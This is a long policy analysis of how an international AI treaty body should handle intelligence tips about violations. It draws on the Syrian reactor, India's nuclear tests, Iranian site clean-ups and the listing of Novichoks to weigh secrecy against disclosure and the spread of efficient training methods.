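In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. The United States believed the building was a nuclear reactor but did not tell the IAEA until 24 April 2008. It said the reactor was not yet operating and contained no nuclear material.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, promised to investigate and deplored the delay (ElBaradei, 2008, *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*). Syria had been obliged to report even its plans for such a facility, so an inspection could have caught a violation before the reactor produced any plutonium. He also criticised Israel for undermining the verification process (UN News, *UN nuclear agency to probe claim on Syrian installation bombed by Israel*). In June he announced that a team would visit Syria that month, and called it "deeply regrettable" that force had been used before the agency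 could establish the facts (UN News, 2008, *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria*).

By then the inspectors could no longer see the building as it had been. The White House said Syria had made every effort to bury the evidence after the attack.

The agency confirmed its findings only in September 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government. The new Syrian authorities had shown inspectors a second site the month before. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that the agency found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, and confirmed that the infrastructure at Deir ez-Zor was consistent with a reactor. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, said that the reactor could have produced material for nuclear weapons (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026)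 and that only the fuel remained to be loaded (The Brussels Times, *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons*, 2026).

The American intelligence about the reactor was right, but other governments waited 18 years for the agency to confirm it. If the agency had received the intelligence while the building stood, and Syria had let inspectors in, they could have documented the reactor within days. Withholding the intelligence denied the agency that chance and let governments that distrusted the United States and Israel doubt the whole account.

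It's less clear that early sharing would have stopped the reactor. Syria could have refused entry, as North Korea had, and loaded the fuel during the months of argument that followed. Bombing would then have been much more dangerous, because it could have spread radioactive material. A government that expects such a delay and is prepared to use force has a reason not to share its intelligence. Faster inspections would weaken that reason, but the government would still have to believe that the treaty body could keep the tip from the suspected state.

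### Whether secrecy brings in more intelligence

Carnegie and Carson say that such a government faces a disclosure dilemma. This arises when revealing intelligence would help expose a violator but would also let others adapt in ways that harm whoever revealed it. For example, if A publishes an intercepted call, B's officials may change how they communicate. There is no dilemma if either the harm or the benefit is missing. A can freely share a commercial satellite image, and it has little reason to share evidence against an ally.

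An international organisation can address this problem by accepting the details in confidence, checking them and circulating only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault and contrast it with the more familiar idea of a conveyor belt that carries information to all members.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea on the IAEA, assembling new data on the intelligence that states had disclosed to the agency and analysing every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that states shared more intelligence after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. A version of the study appears in the 2020 book, whose chapters compare outcomes before and after organisations changed how they protected secrets.

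A before-and-after comparison is weaker if other things changed at the same time. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, dates the agency's reform to the early 1990s, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Until then the agency had mainly checked what members declared about themselves, but it now began to accept intelligence from members about one another. States would presumably have sent more once the agency was willing to take it, even if it had protected their secrets no better than before. The discovery in Iraq also gave them a new reason to look for secret programmes, and the end of the Cold War, which Carnegie and Carson credit with making the reform politically possible, could have encouraged sharing directly. Carnegie and Carson control for many other influences, but they cannot easily separate them all with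 only one agency and one main period of reform.

The measurements have problems too. Nobody outside an intelligence service can count the tips it decided not to send, so outsiders can't tell from a rise in disclosures what fraction of the available intelligence reached the agency. The documents that Carnegie and Carson released with the study come largely from American archives, including the CIA's reading room, and may capture American disclosures better than other countries'. A fall in suspected facilities could mean that fewer states were building them, which is how Carnegie and Carson interpret it, or that some had learned to hide them better.

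The book has similar evidence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian leaders returned to destroy the evidence. The United States was reluctant to share its own intelligence. According to Carnegie and Carson, it disclosed important material after the tribunal adopted stronger procedures for protecting confidential information, and this helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Finding the same pattern in a very different institution makes it more plausible that confidentiality protections themselves encourage disclosure, although political circumstances were changing here too.

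All this supports giving intelligence to a treaty body that can keep it secret. It gives much less support to sharing that intelligence with the parties, and if anything suggests that a state will send less when it expects the treaty body to forward everything. The November 2025 draft would give the United States and China unfiltered access, so anything a state sent to the treaty body would be available to both governments. Carnegie and Carson do still want the organisation to circulate its conclusions and any new evidence it has gathered, because otherwise the other parties would gain little from the secrecy.

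The closed session on North Korea lies between the two. The board saw the pictures themselves because the staff's word alone might not have persuaded it, but the staff first compared them with the agency's own findings. Under an AI treaty, staff could likewise show checked evidence to the states that vote on an inspection, provided the supplier agreed and the suspect was not in the room.

Such arrangements can survive some leaks. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but still found the systems useful because most states and private groups could not. This is less reassuring for an AI treaty, because a state able to hide a large data centre may well be one of the few that can break into the treaty body's systems.

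## How a tip can warn the suspect and weaken later monitoring

If B finds out about A's tip, whether by breaking into the treaty body's computers or in some more ordinary way, it can move or destroy the evidence in its building before inspectors arrive, and the treaty body may be unable to prove its case. B can also work out how A spotted the building and hide the next one better, so A may miss later violations.

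These harms can occur separately. If B learns only that inspectors are coming on Tuesday, it can clear the building but learns nothing about A's satellites. If A publishes its infrared images after the inspection, B can't spoil that inspection, but any government with a secret data centre can study how A detected B's. Delay therefore protects only the current inspection. Leaving out how A knew protects later monitoring, but B can still empty the building knowing only that its address was reported.

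Disclosing a tip can make later violations harder to detect, and this damage is easy to overlook because nobody notices the tips that are missing. Suppose that, among the 1,000 buildings from the last section, 50 of which concealed a violation, violators learn enough from one disclosure to cut A's detection rate from 60 per cent to 45. A would then find 22 or 23 violating buildings instead of 30, and would still wrongly flag 95 innocent ones. The chance that a tip was right would fall from 24 to 19 per cent, and the chance that a building without a tip was in violation would rise from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent. Missing seven or eight more violations is a lot of harm from acting on one tip. If only B learned from the disclosure, though, A's detection rate would fall only for B's violations.

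### What B can learn, and from whom

At a minimum, B would learn that somebody knows about the site. If B had several secret sites, it would then know which to empty first. B could infer from a question about heat that a satellite had detected the building, and from a question about chip purchases that someone had been comparing trade records. B would learn from the date of an inspection how long it had to clean up. A detail that only a few people knew might lead B to an informant, who could be imprisoned or killed.

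B may have a right to see the tip, as the United States and China would under the November 2025 draft. If it doesn't, a friendly government on the council might tell B, perhaps to prevent a misunderstanding. A journalist might also get hold of the tip, or the treaty body might reveal it by asking B for an explanation.

A treaty body can't clear an innocent state without questioning it, and it needs to ask specific questions to get useful answers. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), when the agency asked Iran in 2019 about possible undeclared nuclear material, it also gave Iran the detailed information behind the questions. Sharing such details is less risky when they are publicly available. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) mentions that the agency had asked Iran that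 July to comment on some equipment with possible nuclear uses and on its location. All of that information came from open sources, so Iran learned what interested the agency but nothing about anybody's secret methods.

### India holds back, 1995

In December 1995, American officials thought India was about to test a nuclear weapon, and they had to choose between using their intelligence and protecting it. India had exploded one device in 1974, at Pokhran in the Thar Desert. It had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so unlike B, it wasn't breaking an agreement. But the United States feared that a test would set off an arms race with Pakistan.

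The evidence was poor. Burr (2013), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes e-mails in which arms control staff puzzled over satellite photographs of the site, which one e-mail described as "clear as mud". Some cables that might have led to a test device seemed to change shape from one picture to the next, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle.

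The State Department decided to confront India anyway. Its telegram *Arrange Wisner-Varma Meeting on Testing Issue* (10 December 1995) told the embassy in Delhi to set up an urgent meeting between Ambassador Frank Wisner and A. N. Varma, the principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao. Wisner was in Washington at the time. According to the Indian news site Rediff, Strobe Talbott, a former deputy secretary of state, later told reporters that the government had authorised Wisner to go back and show Varma one of the photographs. Wisner did so and warned that a test would "backfire". President Bill Clinton then telephoned Rao, who said that India would act "responsibly".

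Washington also told friendly governments. On 11 December it instructed the head of its arms control agency, who was visiting Japan, to urge the Japanese to object to a test. Robert Rochlin, a senior scientist at the agency, had argued in a draft paper that if Rao had already decided to test, the United States did not have enough leverage to change his mind and would need all the major states to intervene together.

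The State Department wanted to avoid public statements. Burr says this was because publicity would have revealed what the Americans knew. In *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, a study of American policy towards India's tests, Fair (2005) says instead that officials feared Rao would find it very difficult to back down in public. Both explanations may be right. On 15 December, five days after the first telegram, the *New York Times* reported that the United States suspected India of preparing a test. Some Indians assumed that Washington had planted the story, but the reporter had followed up a lead from an expert outside government.

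Within a week, the intelligence had spread by three of the routes open to a treaty body. The Americans had presented it directly to India and raised the matter with an ally, and the press had found out. The leak did some of the harm officials had feared, because Indian newspapers urged Rao to defy the Americans and test. Rao's foreign minister denied that India had ever planned a test.

Rao did not test, but it is less clear that the photograph stopped him. Fair calls the American intervention successful, and *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), another collection of declassified records, also attributes the retreat to American pressure. But in the State Department's *Additional Testimony and Q's and A's for Congressional Briefing* (1995), written just after Wisner's visit, officials said they did not believe Rao had decided to test. In January the department's intelligence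 bureau judged that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without letting them test. Burr thinks that is what happened, partly because Rao was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. American pressure probably reinforced his caution.

### The surprise of 1998

The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had promised to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal, took office in March 1998. According to Fair, India decided on 8 April to test. Six days later Indian leaders assured a visiting American envoy that they planned nothing hasty, but India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May. "We had zero warning," an American official told Gertz for the newspaper report *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, published the following day. Pakistan conducted its own tests on 28 May.

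The photograph may have helped India hide its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a briefing for the US Congress, Best (1998) says that the 1995 protest may have given India some insight into what American intelligence could detect. Burr goes further, writing that India had learned from 1995 and earlier episodes and concealed its preparations far better in 1998.

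But "earlier episodes" is an important qualification, because India did not learn from Wisner that satellites existed. Fair mentions that in the 1960s the United States tried to dissuade India from building a bomb, partly by sharing intelligence about Chinese nuclear tests. That would have given Indian officials an early idea of what the Americans watched for.

The disclosure also didn't make satellite monitoring useless at once. In the spring of 1996, a few months after Varma saw the picture, American intelligence reportedly noticed new activity at Pokhran under a short-lived BJP government, enough for Washington to urge India again not to test. But the Americans missed that Indian scientists had placed at least one nuclear explosive in a shaft.

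Even in 1998 the concealment wasn't perfect. Diamond (1998), reporting for the Associated Press, found that the first clear signs of a test appeared the night before, when none of the analysts responsible for India were on alert because earlier pictures had shown nothing unusual. An official told Gertz that the satellites "saw and heard nothing", but the official was speaking the day after the tests, and Burr agrees with Diamond that the imagery could have given early warning if anyone had analysed it in time. The site had also been busy since 1995, according to Fair, which made a small increase in activity harder to spot.

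The United States also missed India's 1974 test, although it had not shown India any photographs beforehand. Richelson finds the official reviews of 1974 and 1998 strikingly similar. After the first test, reviewers complained that India had been a low priority and that the agencies had communicated badly. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* quotes their finding that each office assumed the "other guy" was responsible for finding hard evidence. The reviewers also recommended making sure that specialists studied the pictures analysts had requested. In 1998, Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the review of the second failure, said that a great deal of imagery was still left unseen "on the cutting room floor".

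Many American officials also didn't expect a test. They believed India had too much to lose, and several told Fair that the success of 1995 had strengthened this belief. Richelson suspects the same. If so, the 1995 disclosure harmed later monitoring by making the Americans less watchful as well as the Indians more careful. Karl Inderfurth, then the senior American diplomat for South Asia, later called 1998 a policy failure too, because the BJP's manifesto should have prepared Washington for a test. His interview is in an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories.

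The disclosure therefore explains part of the surprise. It probably helped India hide its preparations during April and early May, which may have deprived the Americans of weeks of warning. It doesn't explain the unread pictures from the last night or the trust in Indian assurances, either of which might have caused a surprise by itself.

However, the tests came 29 months after Wisner's meeting. If Washington had kept its photographs secret and Rao had gone ahead, India would already have tested, and preserving the ability to foresee a test would have achieved little. The warning Washington lost in 1998 may not have been much use either. Many officials told Fair that they couldn't have talked the BJP out of testing even if they had known. A few weeks' notice would mainly have given them time to try to dissuade Pakistan from testing in response, and Fair found that nobody had made a plan for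 that. On the evidence available, showing the photograph looks like the right decision, though the case is weaker if Rao was never going to test.

Showing India a photograph may also have protected other sources. Jaswant Singh, a former Indian foreign minister, later suggested that a mole had informed the Americans. Talbott replied that the Americans "had photographs". He could easily say this because India had already seen one. If Wisner had delivered an unexplained accusation, Indian officials would have had more reason to search for a traitor. A treaty body that conceals how it knows something may likewise prompt a search for an informant, whether or not one exists.

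### A site that Iran cleared

India's behaviour shows the harm to later cases, and Lavisan-Shian in Tehran is a good example of the harm to a present case. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly named the site in May 2003 and described it as a biological weapons centre. According to Iran Watch's *Lavizan-Shian Technological Research Center* (2004), commercial satellite pictures showed large buildings there that August. By March 2004 the buildings were gone and the earth had been scraped.

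The site came up at a meeting of the IAEA's board in June 2004. The agency asked for access on 22 June and got in on the 28th, which is quick for an inspectorate, but by then the site had been public knowledge for 13 months. Iran told the inspectors that a physics research centre had worked there on defence against nuclear attack, and that it had demolished the buildings because of a land dispute between the defence ministry and the city of Tehran. It supplied documents to support this. Diplomats told Reuters that the first soil samples contained no nuclear material (Gulf News, *No sign of nuke work at suspect Iran site*), while the United States accused Iran of removing topsoil.

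The agency eventually concluded that Iran had drilled a disc of uranium metal at the site to make flakes, and had then treated the flakes chemically at least twice. But in 2021 it judged that another visit would have no value because the site had been cleared, and in January 2022 it closed its inquiry, citing the levelling of the site, the time that had passed and Iran's failure to provide information. In May 2025, 22 years after the opposition group had named the site, the agency formally concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities there, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025).

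The exposure may not have caused the demolition. The buildings were still standing three months after the announcement, and the announcement had accused Iran of the wrong kind of weapons work. Iran was also facing wider questions about its nuclear programme by then, and may have been closing the centre anyway. The demolition would have affected the inspectors in the same way whatever its cause.

The timing is more suggestive at another Iranian site, Turquzabad. In 2018 Israel announced that it had stolen an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. In *Revealed*, Albright, Heinonen and colleagues found from satellite images that Iran then began emptying a separate warehouse at Turquzabad, which Israel had not yet mentioned. Davenport, of the Arms Control Association, reads the images the same way. Israel's prime minister named the warehouse that September. If these analysts are right, Iran guessed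 from one disclosure that a related site was at risk. A treaty body that asks about one of B's buildings may therefore warn B that related buildings are at risk too.

From early November, the IAEA watched on commercial images as somebody scraped and landscaped the ground at Turquzabad. Its inspectors still found particles of processed uranium when they took samples in February 2019. The agency believes that some containers left the site intact and doesn't know where they went. Iran says it dismantled all of them on the spot. In a reply to the 2025 report, Iran blamed sabotage for contamination at the sites. The cleaning probably removed the most informative material.

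### What carries over to AI

B can't easily hide a data centre after a warning. If its 5,000 chips sit eight to a server, it has 625 servers to remove, each weighing more than 100 kilograms, and A may be watching the road by satellite. The building, the large power connection and the cooling equipment would remain. Inspectors who found them without any chips would at least know to ask B for an explanation.

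But B could still wipe its disks and send the model elsewhere. Training a prohibited model leaves nothing on the chips comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors found at Turquzabad. Once the files and logs are gone, inspectors may have little evidence beyond people's memories and other organisations' records.

If warned, B might therefore leave its chips in place, declare the site late and apologise for an administrative error. Inspectors would confirm that B had failed to declare a data centre, but they might never establish that it had carried out a prohibited run, which is the more serious violation. The 24 hours' notice in the MIRI drafts could give B ample time to do this.

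B can't alter some evidence, however early it hears of the tip. Chip makers keep sales records in their own countries, shippers keep delivery records, and A has its old satellite images. These can show how many chips B bought and roughly how long the building has been running hot, but not usually what the chips were used for. The treaty body loses less when B is warned if it has already collected these records.

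A suspect who has been warned can hide a smaller operation more easily. A cluster just above the September 2025 draft's threshold of 16 H100s might consist of three servers, which would fit in a van. A team doing banned research might not need a large cluster. Because there is so little to photograph, a tip about such a team will probably come from somebody inside it, and the treaty body could lose both the evidence and the informant if the tip leaked. This is a reason to keep tips about research teams much more secret than tips about large data centres.

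Disclosure weakens later monitoring more when a violator can use what it learns. India could arrange its test preparations differently, but B can't train a large model without electricity and chips, even if it knows exactly how A looks for them. Every government already knows that satellites can detect heat. A would give away more by revealing how faint a heat signal its analysts can pick out, and most of all by revealing an intercepted message or a human source. Disclosure does little harm to chip registers, because a manufacturer's customers already know that it reports its sales. If Scher and Thiergart are right that verification should concentrate on tracking chips, a treaty body could discuss many of its tips fairly freely.

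The number of recipients also matters. In 1995 Wisner showed his photograph to one official in one government. A treaty body that circulated A's images to every party would teach the same lesson to all of them, including any that were planning a secret data centre.

In one respect, the Indian case makes disclosure look better than it would be for AI, because Rao's restraint was easy to check. A full-sized nuclear test shakes the ground, and India would probably have announced one anyway. (Even this check had limits, since foreign seismic stations failed to register the two small tests that India reported on 13 May 1998.) If A confronted B about a training run, B could promise to stop but carry on, or finish the run at another site, and neither would produce a seismic signal. Confronting B privately would be worth the risk mainly if B agreed to let someone monitor its chips afterwards.

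## How a tip can pass on technical know-how

Other governments could use a leaked tip to copy B's project. Suppose A's evidence is a file from an engineer inside B's building, which describes a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing. The treaty body needs the file because it shows that B has broken a ban on research, but every government that receives it also learns the method.

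A tip can pass on a method, the fact that an approach works, or the identity of important people and suppliers. Even if the treaty body withholds the technical file and reports only that a developer has cut its computing use tenfold, other developers learn that such a saving is possible. If it names the engineer responsible, they learn whom to hire.

Some methods can be described very briefly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, points out that algorithmic insights are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Some fit into a few lines of code or can be picked up from a glimpse of a screen. A treaty official who cuts 200 pages of notes down to one may therefore still pass on the method.

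Just knowing that an approach works is useful, because research can fail. Suppose a team in country C could spend $100 million trying an approach that would be worth $500 million if it succeeded. The team puts the chance of success at 10 per cent, so the expected return is $50 million and it doesn't try. Then it hears that B has succeeded, and raises its estimate to 60 per cent. The expected return is now $300 million, so trying is worthwhile even though the team still doesn't know how B did it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) repeats a saying about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible.

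The names in a tip matter because few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They also mention the Alsos Mission, in which Britain and the United States captured German nuclear scientists near the end of the Second World War, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. A government might use a tip that names B's best engineers to do something similar. A tip about smuggled chips could also lead a buyer to a dealer who doesn't question customers.

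### A rumour about fluids

A recent case from mathematics shows how little information a competitor may need. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), after hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of these problems, the company set AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first ones started.

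The rumour that somebody had solved the prize problem was partly wrong. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved closely related problems, but not the prize problem. The rumour still helped OpenAI solve it. Both teams relied heavily on methods that two other mathematicians had published.

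OpenAI might have tried the problem soon even without the rumour. It had a new model that was performing far better than earlier ones, and it gives this as another reason for the effort. It says it saw none of the pair's work before they released it. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned its attention to "forcing", the external push on the fluid, after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI also got a hint about the method from the rumour. Companies don't usually announce the rumours that led them nowhere, so one success is weak evidence of how often this happens.

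Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a related effect in which a laboratory publishes proof that it has found a dangerous capability but reveals nothing technical. Advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so a rival infers that this one is probably ahead. In Ding's numerical example, the rival initially puts the chance that the laboratory has reached an important milestone at 22 per cent. A voluntary warning raises this estimate to 60 per cent, and the rival speeds up its own research after about 61 per cent of warnings.

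The belief doesn't rise further because the most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from a rival's pursuit, so they keep quiet more often. If an outside auditor published the findings, the figure would be 70 per cent and the rival would always speed up. A tip about B is closer to the auditor case, since B doesn't choose whether A sends it. Ding picked the numbers for illustration, so only the direction of the effect applies here. The rival in the model speeds up because catching up now looks more valuable, not because it has learned how to do it.

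### Which tips give a method away

The table shows what a recipient with capable engineers might learn from different tips.

| Tip | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|
| Address and heat image of B's building | Roughly how much computing B has there |
| Sales records for 3,000 missing chips | Possibly a supplier willing to hide a sale |
| Name of the lead engineer | Whom to recruit |
| Report that 500 chips did work that normally needs 5,000 | That a tenfold saving is possible |
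| The engineer's notes or training code | The method |

The report about 500 chips is the easiest to misjudge because it contains only numbers, so an official might circulate it as an ordinary compliance finding. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of a similar problem with test results that government AI safety institutes might exchange. If leaked, these results can point competitors to research directions they hadn't considered promising. Thurnherr recommends that the institutes share testing standards by default, but share proprietary model details and test results for unreleased models only with particular allies, if at all.

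The harm a tip does also depends on who reads it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that publication most helps people who could apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves, a range of ability it calls a "Goldilocks zone". A party with no large data centre could do little with B's method, and a party with the world's best developers might soon find it anyway. The treaty body should worry most about parties in between, with plenty of chips and competent engineers a year or two behind.

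### How fast developers copy one another

AI developers have often reproduced each other's advances within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a group that studies trends in AI, mentions "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

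Comparisons of whole models give similar results. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four months on average. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the shorter estimates may understate the gap. It found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests whose questions developers can't see.

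Another country would probably take longer to copy a secret project than these gaps suggest. Developers can question a rival's public model and train their own on the answers, which Epoch AI considers the most helpful of the shortcuts it examined. They also exchange gossip and hire each other's staff. B's hidden project would have no public model, and its engineers presumably couldn't change jobs freely. To copy the project, C would also need to run experiments to find out what works and then do a new training run. The engineer's file would save C many of the experiments, but not the training run.

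*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary, and concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. This strengthens the case for keeping methods out of circulated tips. If C would have found B's method within four months anyway, sharing the file would speed this up only slightly. But if the method would otherwise have stayed in B for years, the treaty body would be responsible for spreading it. A ban on research makes the second case more likely, because compliant developers elsewhere would have stopped looking for it.

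### Why a better method weakens computing limits

A computing limit works only if building a dangerous model takes more computing than the limit allows. When somebody finds a more efficient method, developers can build a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how quickly this happens. They imply that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At that pace, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today, the limit in the MIRI drafts, would need 10^22 FLOP in about 40 to 53 months. The November draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

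One good method could do several years' worth of this damage at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2. With an advance of that size, B would need about 700 chips instead of 5,000 to train the same model in the same time, and could hide them much more easily.

The effect on small clusters is more worrying. The drafts let anyone own up to 16 H100s without declaring them, partly because those chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. With a method 7.2 times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 100 days. The owner would still be breaking the rule that runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval, but no register would list the chips. The saving might be smaller, because the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, according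 to Epoch AI.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the computing needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied, while most progress at the frontier came from extra computing. A treaty limit set well below the frontier is therefore particularly vulnerable to better methods.

A limit on chips would not prevent people from inventing such methods either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could still have produced half of them under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett later helped write the November draft, which bans some research as well as large training runs. A recipient of B's file might also be able to test the method on a cluster too small to declare.

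If the treaty body spreads an efficient training method, it weakens the limit for every party and can't take the method back. That is worse than mishandling the address of a data centre, which may lose it one case and make the next few harder to detect.

### Prohibited research in the November 2025 draft

The November draft handles this danger awkwardly. Article VIII forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and its examples include teaching and publishing. Under Article X, the treaty body must give the United States and China everything it receives. Together, these rules would bar an American official from sending a banned training method to a Chinese counterpart, but would require the treaty body to give the same method to both governments if it received it.

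Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction, because Article VIII binds the parties and the treaty body isn't a party. But A is a party, so if it forwards the engineer's file to the treaty body, it arguably shares prohibited research, especially since it knows where the file will go next.

The drafters can hardly have meant to ban such reports. Article IX requires each party to create secure arrangements for reporting prohibited discoveries made by accident to the treaty body's Research Controls division. The other activities that Article VIII lists, such as funding and hosting, help research along. So the natural reading is that "share" covers spreading research but not reporting it.

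That protects A, but it doesn't stop the treaty body from passing the method on. Suppose a Japanese laboratory accidentally finds a way to cut training costs tenfold, and Japan reports it as required. The treaty body would then have to send the report to Washington and Beijing.

Other clauses partly solve this problem. Inspectors must pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and reports on research must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Inspectors could therefore examine B's code on site, leave it there, and report only that it was prohibited, so the treaty body would have no method to forward. But a whistleblower's file already contains the method, and the draft doesn't let the treaty body remove anything before the two governments see it.

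An amendment could solve this by exempting the technical content of prohibited research from Article X. The two governments would still learn that B had broken the rules and on what scale, but their experts could study the method only on the treaty body's computers. The governments might refuse, since each would want to analyse the evidence itself. They could also argue that giving the method to both at once leaves neither ahead. Even if that is true, the treaty is supposed to stop anyone from using the method, and each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

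### Novichok and the chemical weapons treaty

Governments faced a similar choice over Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union secretly developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s, when states were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments did not try to include the agents in the treaty because they feared exposing their sources and methods and helping others to make the poisons. When the treaty opened for signature in 1993, its list of the most dangerous chemicals did not mention Novichoks.

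Using them as weapons was still illegal, since the treaty bans using any toxic chemical to harm people. But its strictest rules on declarations and inspections applied only to listed chemicals. They may also have been left off the list for a commercial reason. *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, a Law in Action blog post, quotes Koblentz as saying that people feared having to regulate the ingredients, which could have burdened the chemical industry.

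Vil Mirzayanov, a former chemist in the Soviet programme, published the structures in a book in 2009. Knowing a structure is not the same as knowing how to make the chemical, but from then on, leaving the structures out of the treaty did little to keep them secret. The list still did not change until after March 2018, when somebody used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

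The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, confirmed Britain's identification of the poison that April. It left the chemical's name and structure out of its public summary and gave them only in a classified report, which Russia and more than 190 other member governments could read. This seems a reasonable compromise. Chemists in other countries needed the structure to check the finding, and if Russia had made the poison, it learned nothing new from the report. The public had less need for these details because they had no vote on what to do next.

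The OPCW also asked its scientific advisers to gather what the open literature said about new nerve agents. By April 2020 it still hadn't released their report. Keeping such a review secret can make sense even though the material is already published, because the review can save a poisoner a lot of searching.

In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the list. The OPCW's council approved this in January 2019, in what The Moscow Times described as a confidential decision. Russia made its own proposal, and the OPCW didn't publish the details of that either. But companies need to know which chemicals the rules cover in order to follow them, and the US Commerce Department revealed the details when it asked companies how the new rules would affect their business.

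All the treaty's members agreed on the additions in November 2019, and the OPCW set out the full text in December. The listing may also have revealed which published accounts of the structures the experts took seriously. Those accounts had disagreed, and Russia had proposed another group of chemicals that some of them described as Novichoks. The OPCW's staff judged that this group didn't meet the criteria, and Russia dropped it.

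But waiting so long gave states time to dismantle facilities before the new rules took effect in June 2020, and the rules didn't require states to declare facilities that were already gone. In April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish the centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the work on Novichoks began. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia demolished the centre in time, it would never have to declare it. An earlier listing would have created a duty to declare such work while the buildings still stood, although Russia denied ever producing the agents and might not have complied.

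An AI treaty would have the same difficulty with banned research. A precise list of prohibited methods would reveal which methods work, while a vague one would leave honest researchers unsure what is banned. The November draft partly avoids this by defining banned research by its effects, such as dramatically reducing the computing needed to train advanced systems. But its Research Controls division must also answer researchers' questions about what is allowed, and detailed answers could gradually add up to the precise list the draft avoids.

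### Evidence that parties can't examine

The main objection to withholding methods is that parties can't judge a violation they aren't allowed to examine. Suppose the treaty body announces that party B has used a banned method but shows nobody the code. B replies that the code is ordinary medical research, which the treaty allows. Party C then has to decide whom to believe, without seeing the code, before it votes on sanctions.

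Many violations can be reported without passing on technical know-how. Parties can use chip counts, electricity records and computer logs to decide whether B hid a data centre or exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and none of this evidence has to include a new method. The objection is much stronger for banned research, because somebody has to look at the code to see what it does.

The treaty body could instead train one small model with B's method and another with a standard method, then tell the parties how much computing each had needed. That would be good evidence that B's research was more than a medical project. Every party would also learn that the saving was possible, which may be enough to start them looking for it.

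Or each party could send an expert to inspect the code under supervision. Supervision would stop the experts from copying files, but not from remembering a short idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the part they need. One group of experts could look at B's code while another checked the computer logs. The researchers think that protection against highly capable states could also require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and communication, and that some measures could take years to prepare.

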